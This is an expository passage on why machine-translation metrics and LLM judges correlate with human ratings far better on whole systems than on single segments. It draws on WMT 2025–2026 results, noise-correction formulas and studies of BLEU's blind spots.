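One can test the formula directly by varying n and measuring the correlation. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) did this in *ΔBLEU* for programs that reply to Twitter messages. They compared seven systems in 12 pairs on 2,114 messages, and five crowdworkers rated each reply on a five-point scale. For each group of M messages, they calculated the difference between two systems' average human ratings and the difference between their metric scores. They then correlated these two differences over many groups, with M ranging from 1 to 100.

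Galley and colleagues used groups of 100 for their main results because earlier work on translation had found that correlations increase substantially with group size. Larger groups would have left too few data points, with confidence intervals too wide to support any conclusion. With groups of 100 and only well-rated replies as references, BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.343 with human ratings. Averaged sentence-level BLEU scores reached 0.330, which is practically the same. Galley and colleagues therefore suspect that group size, more than the pooling of counts across sentences, explains why earlier studies found sentence-level BLEU far worse than BLEU on whole test sets. Their new metric, ΔBLEU, which weights each reference reply by its human rating, reached 0.484.

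Those are low correlations for averages over 100 replies, and the formula allows two explanations. The systems may have been so similar that 100 replies were too few, as with the smaller distance between systems in the worked example, or BLEU may have been poor at judging these systems, in which case more replies would not help. Distinguishing the two requires correlations at several group sizes. In principle, the correlation would still be rising with group size in the first case and would have levelled off in the second.

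Large group sizes generally leave too few data points to estimate a correlation reliably. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) tested metrics on programs that turn structured data into text. It reports statistically significant correlations with human ratings throughout at sentence level, most of them between 0.49 and 0.59, but only one significant correlation at system level. The formula gives the correlation for an unlimited number of systems, and a test with only a handful can produce a much higher or lower one.

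Correlations do not always rise with length. When Turian and colleagues assembled random sets of up to 50 sentences, they were surprised to find that some metrics agreed less well with people on the longer sets. They think this happened because short texts rarely contain the long matching word sequences that distort these metrics' scores. This is possible because BLEU's score for a set of sentences is not the average of its sentence scores. A longer text changes what affects BLEU's score as well as reducing the noise, and the formula accounts only for the reduction in noise.

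### Shared difficulty and dependent errors

The formula treats each system's deviations as a separate random draw. In most tests, however, all systems translate the same segments, and some segments are harder for all of them. A hard segment lowers every system's average by about the same amount, so it has little effect on how the systems compare.

In the BLEU study, Papineni and colleagues divided their 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and computed BLEU for each block. Two of the commercial programs averaged 0.081 and 0.090, with standard deviations across blocks of 0.025 and 0.020. If the programs had translated different blocks, the difference of 0.009 would have given a t-statistic of about 1.3, below the 1.7 needed for significance. But they had translated the same blocks, and their scores rose and fell together, so comparing them block by block gave a t-statistic of 3.4.

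Difficulty can also make a metric look better on single sentences than it is. In a 2009 mailing-list discussion, *WMT09 shared evaluation task results*, one participant suspected that most metrics got most of their segment-level correlation from recognising difficult segments. That would explain why they did so poorly at choosing the better of two translations of the same segment, where difficulty is equal on both sides. Suppose that in the worked example difficulty accounts for half the variance of U and V and all of their covariance. The within-system correlation is still 0.33, but the within-item correlation, measured across systems on a single shared segment, is only 0.07. For averages over 920 shared segments, the correlation across systems is 0.96. For tests on shared segments, the formula should therefore use the deviations that remain after subtracting each segment's difficulty, and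 the series in n starts from the within-item correlation.

Real tests also don't fully meet the assumption that errors on different sentences are independent. If errors tend to go in the same direction, averaging removes them more slowly. When every pair of n errors has the same correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation for the errors of different LLM judges, averaging over judges instead of sentences. Their ten judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

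Sentences from one news story share a topic, names and vocabulary, so a metric that misses a synonym in one will probably miss it in the next. The 500 sentences in the BLEU study came from 40 stories, about 12 per story. If errors within a story correlated at 0.1, which is a guess for illustration, the 500 sentences would average out errors about as well as 230 independent ones. The correlation would then approach corr(A,B) more slowly as the test set grew, but the limit would be the same. An error that a metric makes on all of one system's output belongs to B and not to V because it is the same in every sentence, so a larger test set measures it more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

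On the human side, U also reflects both real differences in quality and careless or unusually strict ratings of individual sentences. Even a perfect metric would therefore have a corr(U,V) below 1, and part of METEOR's low correlation for single sentences must come from the human ratings.

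## How much of the gap comes from the human raters?

METEOR's correlation with human ratings is 0.964 for Chinese–English systems but 0.331 for their individual sentences. Noise in the human ratings explains part of this gap, but probably not most of it, because correcting for plausible amounts of noise raises the sentence figure only to between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

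Write a human score as T + E, where T is the part that would recur if people rated the item again and E is the part that would not. The reliability of the scores is var T / (var T + var E). If E is unrelated to the metric's scores, it adds nothing to their covariance with the human scores, but it does add to the variance in the denominator of r. Random variation in the grader's own scores has the same effect. Together they give the attenuation formula:

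observed r = true r × √(human reliability × grader reliability)

METEOR always gives the same translation the same score, so its reliability is 1. If the human reliability is 0.5, even a perfect metric can reach a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, and METEOR's observed correlation of 0.331 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.331 / 0.71, or about 0.47. The maximum is lower for an LLM judge whose answers vary from run to run. If the judge's reliability is 0.8, it can reach only √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63.

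The usual way to estimate reliability is to have two people rate the same items. If their errors are independent and equally large, the two sets of ratings have only T in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability of one rating. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The table shows the effect of averaging when ρ is 0.3, for a perfect metric and for one with a true correlation of 0.6.

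| Ratings per item | Reliability of the average | Perfect metric | Metric with true r of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

So the same metric can look weak or fairly good depending on how many people rated each sentence.

### How noisy were METEOR's judges?

Banerjee and Lavie report that agreement between judges on single sentences was not extremely high, but they give no figure. A rough substitute is the correlation of 0.46 that a second human judge reached in Kulesza and Shieber's Chinese–English study. If the two judges in the METEOR study were about that consistent, their average score had a reliability of 0.63, and METEOR's true correlation with human judgment was about 0.42.

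If noise in the human ratings explained the whole gap, METEOR's true correlation on sentences would be 0.964, the same as on systems. The reliability of the human ratings would then have to be (0.331 / 0.964)², or 0.12. Because the ratings are averaged over two judges, this means the judges' ratings would correlate at only 0.06. Turian and colleagues' two judges agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.019. METEOR's judges must have been more consistent than that, because a correlation of 0.019 would have limited any metric's correlation with their ratings to 0.19, and METEOR's was higher on every system.

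Banerjee and Lavie also tried normalising the human ratings, which raised METEOR's sentence-level correlation with them from 0.347 to 0.403 on Arabic and from 0.331 to 0.365 on Chinese. METEOR's scores did not change, so the whole increase came from the human side, which is some direct evidence of noise in the ratings. If normalising only removed noise, the reliability of the ratings rose in proportion to the square of the correlation, by 35% for Arabic and 22% for Chinese. A reliability of 0.5, for example, would have become 0.67 for Arabic and 0.61 for Chinese.

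Normalising can correct for a judge who is strict throughout, but correcting for one who misread a particular sentence takes more ratings of that sentence. A later replication of WMT's 2013 human evaluation collected repeated ratings for each segment and found that the best segment-level metrics performed better than researchers had believed. METEOR was one of three metrics that no other metric significantly outperformed, either for Spanish–English or for nine language pairs combined. Some of the apparent weakness of metrics on single segments therefore came from the human ratings.

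Noise in the human ratings can't explain why one metric correlates better than another with those same ratings. The attenuation formula multiplies every metric's correlation by the same factor, which depends on the reliability of the human ratings, so the ratio between two metrics' correlations stays the same.

### Second annotators scored as metrics

Another way to judge a metric's sentence scores is to rank a second human annotator alongside the metrics. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did this in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* for seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, using one set of MQM annotations as the standard. Under MQM, experienced annotators mark the errors in a translation, and its score depends on their number and severity. Each "annotator" was a group of raters who had covered the test set between them. No rater belonged to more than one group,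 because that would have inflated the agreement between groups.

On the 2020 English–German data, two further sets of MQM annotations agreed with the standard annotations on 96% and 90% of comparisons between systems, with each comparison weighted by its statistical certainty. They agreed on only 59% and 57% of comparisons between translations of the same segment. The two pairs of percentages are not directly comparable, because the segment measure also requires annotators to agree on ties. Still, annotators often disagree about which of two translations is better, even though they nearly always agree about how the systems compare.

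The additional MQM annotators consistently ranked at the top only on the 2020 data. For English–German in 2023, the best automatic metric agreed with the standard on 62.5% of translation pairs, while three additional sets of MQM annotations agreed on 58.4%, 57.7% and 46.7%.

A metric can correlate with one annotator's scores better than a second annotator does and still misjudge single sentences, as the attenuation formula shows. Suppose human reliability is 0.5. Two equally noisy annotators' scores then correlate at 0.5. The formula multiplies a noise-free metric's true correlation with quality by the square root of the reliability, which is 0.71. A metric with a true correlation of 0.8 therefore reaches 0.57 and ranks above the second annotator. Any true correlation above 0.71 is enough, and at 0.71 the metric still leaves half the variance in quality unexplained.

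Proietti and colleagues also think it is too early to claim human parity. Some of the annotations may have been poor. On English–German in 2023, most human annotators were statistically tied with BLEU even at comparing systems, although that test had only 145 usable segments. The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart on fluency alone. On one test set, a metric given only the translation, with no source to check it against, did as well as a human annotator at comparing systems and better at comparing translations.

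How human raters rank against metrics also depends on the statistic used. DiIanni and Deutsch ranked two repeat rounds of human annotation among the metrics for English–German in 2023. The human rounds came 5th and 8th by tie-aware accuracy, the measure behind the translation-pair percentages above, but 1st and 2nd by pairwise difference Pearson, a measure that DiIanni and Deutsch propose. Pairwise difference Pearson takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for every pair of translations of the same segment, then correlates the two sets of differences over the whole test set.

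| Grader | Tie-aware accuracy | Pairwise difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Human, second round | 0.586 | 0.568 |
| Human, third round | 0.577 | 0.548 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.596 | 0.501 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.604 | 0.488 |
| BLEU | 0.520 | 0.242 |

Tie-aware accuracy depends only on which translation is better, so swapping two nearly equal translations counts as much as swapping a good one and a terrible one. Pairwise difference Pearson gives more weight to large differences. The human rounds rank higher on it, which suggests that annotators agree about serious errors and differ mostly over small ones. Separately, DiIanni and Deutsch added random noise to a copy of the human scores and compared it with the original. Their measure, pairwise difference Pearson, fell by a smaller proportion than tie-aware accuracy did.

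However, DiIanni and Deutsch assumed that people judge better than metrics, and counted it in their measure's favour that it ranked the human rounds highest. The human rounds' 1st and 2nd places are therefore not independent evidence for that assumption. On Chinese–English, the new measure also ranked the human rounds higher than tie-aware accuracy did, but both measures ranked XCOMET-Ensemble first.

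The human figures also make it possible to correct the metrics' correlations for noise in the ratings. If 0.568 is the reliability of one round of annotation, a perfect metric would reach 0.75 on pairwise difference Pearson. MetricX-23-QE's 0.501 then corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.66, and BLEU's 0.242 to about 0.32. Noise lowers both correlations considerably, but even the corrected figures are far below 1.

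### Agreement on failures and on small errors

In 2025, WMT collected two human judgments per translation on a larger scale (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). In 14 language pairs, two annotators each marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100.

One test was to find catastrophic translations, which Lavie and colleagues define as those the first annotator scored below 10. The figures below are F1 scores, with each automatic grader's cut-off chosen to give its best result.

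| Translation from English into | Second annotator | Best automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

In the first three languages, some systems had produced the wrong language, dialect or script. The two annotators largely agreed about these failures, and the automatic graders missed more of them, so noisy ratings can't explain the graders' errors here. In the other three languages, the second annotator did no better, or only slightly better, than the best grader, so much of the apparent error there may come from the ratings.

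The annotators' error markings follow a similar pattern. In translations into Maasai, where they often marked a whole segment as wrong, the second annotator's markings matched the first's with an F1 of 93%. For Japanese and Chinese, F1 was only 12%, close to the 10% and 9% of the best automatic systems. The second annotator averaged 47% over the 14 language pairs, while no automatic system averaged more than 14% over all 16 pairs in the test.

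A single human score is therefore a fairly good standard for finding complete failures, but a poor one for deciding which of two decent translations is slightly better. A low correlation with human scores on such close cases is weak evidence against a grader.

### Disagreement that more ratings do not resolve

So far, E has stood for accidents that would not recur. But two people can also disagree because they want different things from a translation, and that disagreement would recur if they rated it again. Suppose that shared views of quality account for 50% of the variance in one person's ratings, personal standards for 30% and accidents for 20%. The same person's ratings on two occasions would correlate at 0.8, but two people's ratings would correlate at only 0.5. The reliability is 0.8 if the grader is supposed to predict that person's ratings, and 0.5 if it is supposed to predict people's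 ratings in general.

A metric that captured the shared views perfectly would correlate with this rater at √0.5, or 0.71. One that had also learned the rater's personal standards would reach √0.8, or 0.89, without being any better at judging translations for other people. Proietti and colleagues worry about this kind of fitting and cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers tuned it to the raters. A higher rank may reflect a closer match to particular raters or to their instructions. In the team's tests, annotators who followed a simpler scoring procedure often agreed much less with the MQM standard than other MQM annotators did.

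Averaging over many raters removes both chance errors and personal standards, leaving an average opinion that is useful for choosing a system to serve many people. But some items have no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what this means for tests of LLM judges, comparing two ways of asking for a rating. In forced choice, a rater must pick one option, such as yes or no. In response-set rating, the rater selects every option that seems reasonable, which can include both yes and no.

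Forced choice can make different situations look the same. Suppose 100 people are asked whether a chatbot's reply is rude. In one case, all 100 think either answer is reasonable and pick one at random. In another, 50 are sure it is rude and 50 are sure it isn't. Forced choice gives a split of about 50 to 50 both times, and a judge that answers "yes" agrees with about half the raters. With response sets, where raters mark every answer they find reasonable, all 100 raters in the first case would accept the judge's answer, while 50 in the second case would still reject it.

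The attenuation formula doesn't distinguish between these cases either. It would treat both splits as noise around a true answer and raise the judge's correlation accordingly. But in the first case the judge has made no mistake to correct, and in the second the result depends on whose opinion counts. Collecting more votes would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't settle it. A single vote, such as one user's choice between two replies on the comparison website Chatbot Arena, doesn't even show that there is a split.

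Consistent differences between annotators can also affect whole-system results. For English–Maasai, Lavie and colleagues found that GEMBA-v2, an LLM-based metric, was in the top group for comparing systems when measured against the first annotator's scores, with an agreement of 0.682. Measured against the second annotator's scores, its agreement fell to 0.558 and it dropped to the tenth group. This is only one language pair, so chance may have played a part. But if the two annotators consistently valued different things, rating more segments would not make the two results converge.

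## Do current translation metrics still show the gap?

Current metrics still agree with people much more closely on whole systems than on translations of a single segment, although the best of them are far better on segments than BLEU. It is less clear which metrics are best. In WMT's 2025 test, LLM judges did best on systems, but much simpler metrics did best on segments. In 2026, WMT changed the human ratings, the references and the segment statistic, and LLM judges did best on both systems and segments.

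### From word matching to prompted models

WMT has tested metrics against human judgments since 2008. Wei's correlations for BLEU, above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for segments, come from these tests. The tests also produced many rated translations that developers can use to train new metrics. WMT (2026) lists rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct-assessment scores from 2016 to 2022 and MQM scores from 2020 to 2024.

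The first step away from BLEU did not require human ratings. BERTScore uses a neural language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It pairs words in the translation with words in the reference that have similar embeddings, then computes precision and recall from the similarities. A synonym such as "addressed" for "spoke" therefore gets partial credit. YiSi-1 works similarly but gives rare words more weight. Another metric, chrF, still compares surface text, but it matches runs of characters instead of whole words, so a word with a different ending can partly match.

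COMET and MetricX learn what raters penalise from human ratings, so nobody has to write a formula for it. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings and predicts a score from all three. Its developers trained it mainly on direct-assessment scores from WMT's 2017 to 2019 tests. MetricX-25 starts from a larger language model with 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on direct-assessment scores adjusted for each rater's strictness, then on a mixture of unadjusted scores and MQM scores.

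GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, also drops the training on ratings. It prompts a general-purpose LLM to rate a translation and uses the number the model writes as the score. The 2025 version, GEMBA-v2, runs on GPT-4.1 mini and needs no reference. TASER, another LLM-based metric, uses OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, and has versions with and without a reference.

Training metrics on human ratings had clearly improved how well they scored individual segments. On WMT's 2023 English–German data, for instance, MetricX-23-QE's pairwise difference Pearson correlation was about twice BLEU's. Trained metrics did well again in 2024, so the 2025 results were probably a surprise to most people.

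### How WMT scored the graders in 2025

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic graders on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. To make the test hard, they selected segments with the help of a program that predicts difficulty from the source text, then had raters score only the half that the systems had translated most differently. The segments were closer to paragraphs than to sentences.

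For 14 language pairs, raters used error span annotation (ESA), in which they mark errors and then score the translation from 0 to 100. On that scale, 33 means flawed and 66 means good. For Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, they used MQM, which generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The main results use only the first of the two sets of ESA ratings.

On whole systems, the graders' score was soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts a pair of systems as right or wrong, even if the two are so close that the raters' own order could be chance. SPA replaces the two orders with two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the metric's. Each is near 0 if system A is clearly better than system B, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and near 0.5 if the scores can't separate them. Then

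SPA = average over all pairs of systems of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

If the raters clearly prefer A, with a p-value of 0.02, a metric with a p-value of 0.10 scores 0.92 for this pair, and one with 0.60 scores 0.42. If the raters' p-value is instead 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55, they disagree about the order, but the metric still scores 0.90 because neither result is firm.

On segments, the score was an accuracy that also counts ties. For every pair of translations of the same segment, the grader is right if it prefers the translation the rater preferred, or if both gave the two translations equal scores:

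accuracy = (C + T) / all pairs

where C is the number of pairs in the same order and T the number that both sides tied. A tie on one side only is an error. This would be unfair to trained metrics, whose scores have many decimals and almost never tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore introduced tie calibration in 2023. It treats any two metric scores that differ by no more than a threshold ε as tied, and chooses the ε that gives the metric its highest accuracy on the test data.

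Two control metrics, which WMT calls sentinel metrics, provide baselines for these numbers. One uses only the source text and the other only the translation. The source-only metric gives all translations of a segment the same score, so it ties every pair and is right only when the rater also tied them. Its average accuracy of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that raters tied. A grader that ordered every pair at random would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40.

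### LLM judges on systems, simple metrics on segments

These are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Grader | Kind | Systems (SPA) | Segments (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted LLM | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | prompted LLM with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted LLM | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted LLM | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
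| chrF | character matching | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | word matching | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Translation-only control | trained | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only control | trained | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM-based graders took the top three places for judging whole systems. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three for judging single segments, where even BLEU scored higher than COMET-22 and MetricX-25. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) summarizes the test as showing that LLM-based metrics did best on systems but surface and embedding metrics beat them on segments.

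The averages do show this, but YiSi-1's lead on segments is small, and no grader judged segments well. YiSi-1 scored 0.558, only 0.009 above TASER-Ref. It put at most about 69% of the pairs that raters did not tie in the raters' order (0.558 / 0.807). The translation-only control, which cannot measure accuracy, scored 0.494, well over half of the way from chance to YiSi-1's score.

WMT's organisers ran twelve general-purpose LLMs as judges with one standard prompt, and eleven of them scored below 0.40 on segments, which is worse than a coin flip. Claude 4 was among the eleven, although it ranked systems better than any metric that wasn't LLM-based. A judge that was really worse than chance at comparing translations should not be that good at comparing systems. Ties probably explain the low segment scores. LLMs tend to reuse a few round numbers, so they often give several translations of a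 segment the same score. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't break ties that already exist.

For example, suppose a rater ties 20 of 100 pairs of translations, and an LLM judge ties 70, including 16 of those 20. The rater has a preference in 26 of the other 30 pairs, and the judge agrees with 21 of them. The judge is therefore right about four times in five when both have a preference, but its accuracy over all pairs is (16 + 21) / 100, or 0.37. Picking a winner at random for every pair would average 0.40. Averaged over hundreds of segments, the same coarse scores can still separate two systems. Ties may not fully explain the low accuracies, though. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy of 0.176 is below even the 0.193 for tying every pair, which proper tie calibration should rule out, so missing or unusable answers may also have lowered some of these figures.

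The comparison was also uneven, because the twelve LLMs worked without the reference translation that YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU rely on. Adding a reference to TASER, for example, raised its accuracy on segments from 0.499 to 0.549, but its SPA only from 0.833 to 0.846.

Although chrF ranks far above GPT-4.1 in the main segment results, GPT-4.1 was better at finding catastrophic translations, those that raters had scored below 10. Lavie and colleagues examined six languages using the same ratings, and GPT-4.1 did better in all of them. For Serbian, it reached an F1 of 74%, compared with 17% for chrF.

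### The organisers' explanations

Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple metrics did and tried several explanations. They first suspected SPA, the new system-level statistic. SPA needs a score for every segment, so it uses the average of BLEU's segment scores instead of BLEU's standard score from pooled counts. But when they replaced SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which doesn't need this substitute, BLEU only went from 0.770 to 0.767 and GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849. Cavalin and colleagues claim that averaged sentence scores are far better than pooled BLEU, but if pooling did as much harm as they found, BLEU should have dropped sharply here.

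Another possible explanation was that some translation systems had been trained to score well on the metrics. A developer can use COMET as a reward during training, which teaches the system to produce translations that COMET scores highly, including some that people don't like. The organisers recomputed SPA using only systems that were unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 moved by less than 0.01. This explains much of the trained metrics' weakness at the system level. The organisers did not repeat the analysis for segments, so it is unclear whether such training also explains the more surprising segment-level result.

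The quality of the references also mattered. In five language pairs, raters ranked the human reference above every system, and in three others they ranked it near the middle. BLEU's average system-level score was 0.151 lower in the second group, and the other string and embedding metrics dropped by similar amounts. GPT-4.1's score fell by only 0.030. The simple metrics did well partly because much of the test had good references, so a company with mediocre references, or none, is unlikely to get the same results from them.

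The organisers also point to the long, difficult segments, the smaller number of them and the wider range of languages, but they did not test these factors separately and call for further analysis. The selection of segments could also have played a part, because the organisers used chrF itself to pick the half that systems had translated most differently. This favours segments whose translations differ a lot in their characters, which may be where a character-matching metric can best tell translations apart.

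### Pooled scores and segment difficulty

WMT's accuracy compares only translations of the same segment. The reason is clearest in the English–German results from 2024, which DiIanni and Deutsch used to compare statistics:

| Metric | Pooled Pearson | Within-item Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 |
| Source-only control | 0.262 | 0 |

The control easily beats BLEU on pooled correlation just by identifying difficult segments. Robinson's equation, with segments as the groups, gives the most it could gain this way. If a quarter of the variance in human scores lies between segments, a control that predicted every segment's average score exactly would have a pooled correlation of √0.25, or 0.5, without distinguishing good translations from bad ones.

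BLEU has the opposite problem. Its score for a segment depends heavily on the reference's wording and length, which vary between segments in ways that have little to do with translation quality. That variation would explain why BLEU's pooled correlation is lower than its within-item correlation.

The within-item correlation has its own weakness, because it gives each segment's correlation the same weight. If all translations of a segment are about equally good, their order is mostly noise, but it counts as much as the order on a segment where one system failed completely. Pairwise difference Pearson, which correlates score differences within segments, avoids both problems.

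A little algebra shows how this works. For n translations of a segment with metric scores xᵢ and human scores yᵢ,

Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) = 2n Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the segment's averages. If every segment has the same number of translations and each pair counts in both directions, pairwise difference Pearson is therefore the pooled correlation after subtracting each segment's average from its scores. Difficulty drops out, and segments with large differences in quality count for more. The source-only control has no differences to correlate, so it can gain nothing. A judge that ties two nearly equal translations also loses little, whereas under tie-calibrated accuracy it would lose the whole pair.

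### The 2026 results

In 2026 WMT adopted pairwise difference Pearson for segments and kept SPA for systems. It also changed the language pairs and the references. WMT listed 21 pairs and asked participants who could not cover them all to prioritize eight, including Czech–German and English–Northern Sámi. It replaced references that people had written from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected.

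Raters used a new protocol, contrastive ESA, which shows them three systems' translations of the same text on one screen. They mark errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or less means someone has to translate the text again. Seeing the translations together should make comparisons more consistent. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a 2025 experiment in which annotators agreed better when they marked errors in two translations at once. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, caution that nobody could know in advance how the new ratings would differ from earlier ones.

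Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, reprint some of WMT's results for the eight priority pairs:

| Grader | Systems (SPA) | Segments (pairwise difference Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly (on Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
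| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

The strongest LLM judges now lead by a wide margin on segments, even without a reference translation, but not all LLM judges do this well. Zheng and colleagues write that all LLM-based graders clearly outperform conventional metrics such as chrF, yet in their own table gemba-poly, which runs on an older and smaller model, ranks below chrF at both levels.

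It is unclear how much of the change since 2025 comes from better judges. The formula for chrF did not change between the two years, but its system-level SPA rose from 0.789 to 0.890, so the 2026 test must have been easier for it. The best LLM judge's SPA rose by less, from 0.849 to 0.924. At the segment level, the statistic itself changed to one that penalizes judges much less for giving many ties. Newer models, different references and more consistent ratings may also have helped, but these effects can't be separated using the two sets of results alone. Computing pairwise difference Pearson on the 2025 scores, which WMT has published, would at least show how much the change of statistic contributed.

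### Comparing scores from the two levels

Subtracting a grader's segment score from its system score doesn't meaningfully measure the gap, because the two scales have different baselines and scoring rules. For 2025 the difference is 0.227 for BLEU and 0.360 for GPT-4.1, but this doesn't show that the gap grew with the move to LLMs. A grader with no information about the translations gets about 0.5 on systems, but on segments it gets about 0.40 if it guesses and 0.193 if it ties everything. SPA, the system-level measure, also gives partial credit for close calls, while segment accuracy gives none.

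The 2026 figures are even less alike, since one is an agreement score and the other a correlation. A rough conversion is possible. If the differences in human and metric scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the two agree on the order of

½ + arcsin(r) / π

of the pairs. Gemini's 0.736 then corresponds to about 76% of pairs of translations, chrF's 0.601 to 71% and spBLEU's 0.566 to 69%. Real human scores bunch up near the top of the scale, so these percentages are only approximate.

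The 76% for translations and the 0.924 for systems would measure different abilities even if they were on the same scale. Averaging over many segments removes most of the noise from a comparison of systems, but a comparison of two translations relies on one rating of each. Adding segments to the test would therefore tend to raise the figure for systems but not the one for translations. Readers can safely compare graders within one column, or compare a grader's segment score with the score expected from guessing and the score a second annotator achieves.

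WMT's segment scores also measure something different from METEOR's weak score of 0.331. That score was a within-system correlation, which measures how well a metric separates one system's good translations from its bad ones. WMT now tests how well a metric ranks different systems' translations of the same text. The search for catastrophic translations is closer to METEOR's test, as is a task WMT added in 2026, in which graders must identify the segments that contain no errors and can go to readers unchecked.

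Strong LLM judges have the best record at comparing whole systems. They came first in both years and did not need references. On single segments they have probably overtaken word matching, but the evidence is one year's results under a new statistic, and their verdicts are still far from dependable. Zheng and colleagues tested their own LLM-based metric, TransRubric, on 651 pairs of Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations, each pair from the same source text. It preferred the same translation as a panel of experts in only 59.9% of pairs, though ten professional annotators averaged less, at 54.7%.

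## When does agreement on whole systems fail as well?

A high system-level correlation holds only for systems like the ones tested. A metric that ranked those systems well may be wrong about a system that makes different kinds of errors, or fail to separate systems that are closer in quality. In some tests, one or two very bad systems produced most of the correlation. Averaging over a larger test set brings the correlation closer to a limit, but that limit also depends on which systems are included.

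### Different translations with the same BLEU score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in 2006, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, that researchers relied on BLEU too heavily. They started by counting how many word orders can share one score. BLEU rewards word order only through runs of words that match a reference. One can therefore cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words don't form a matching pair, and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A translation with k words and b matching pairs falls into k − b pieces, which allow

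(k − b)!

different orders. The length stays the same, so the brevity penalty does too.

One system's translation from 2005 begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 pairs of adjacent words that match the references. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken" and gets the same score. For some sentences in that evaluation, the number of orders exceeded 10⁷³. Words that match nothing in the references are also interchangeable, so replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score.

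Translations from real systems can also match the references about equally well and still differ greatly in quality. The same evaluation included a sentence about an Iranian minister, Kharazi, who was going to boycott a conference. One translation left out the boycott, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 for adequacy. Another wrote "will not attend" and got 5 and 4. The worse translation matched more single words and word pairs, the two matched equally many three-word runs, and the better one matched two more four-word runs. Over a whole test set, such errors cancel only if they affect all systems alike, so they don't cancel if one system regularly conveys the right meaning in words that the references don't use.

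The better translation came from such a system, one of seven entries in NIST's 2005 Arabic–English evaluation. English speakers who didn't read Arabic had chosen among automatic translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. The seven BLEU scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.52. Human judges ranked the edited entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. With this entry included, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in the entries' adequacy scores and 0.2% of the variance in fluency. Without it, the figures were 87% and 74%.

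Because a partly human entry is an unusual competitor, Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested a fully automatic system, Systran, which was based on hand-written rules. They compared it with two statistical systems for French–English translation. One had learned from 14 to 15 million words per language. The other had learned from 1/64 of that data, and the researchers chose it because its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for adequacy and fluency. The three BLEU scores lay between 0.18 and 0.30, and Systran's was far lower than the judges' ratings warranted. The test sentences came from the same collection of parliamentary debates as the statistical systems' training data, which probably helped those systems match the references' wording.

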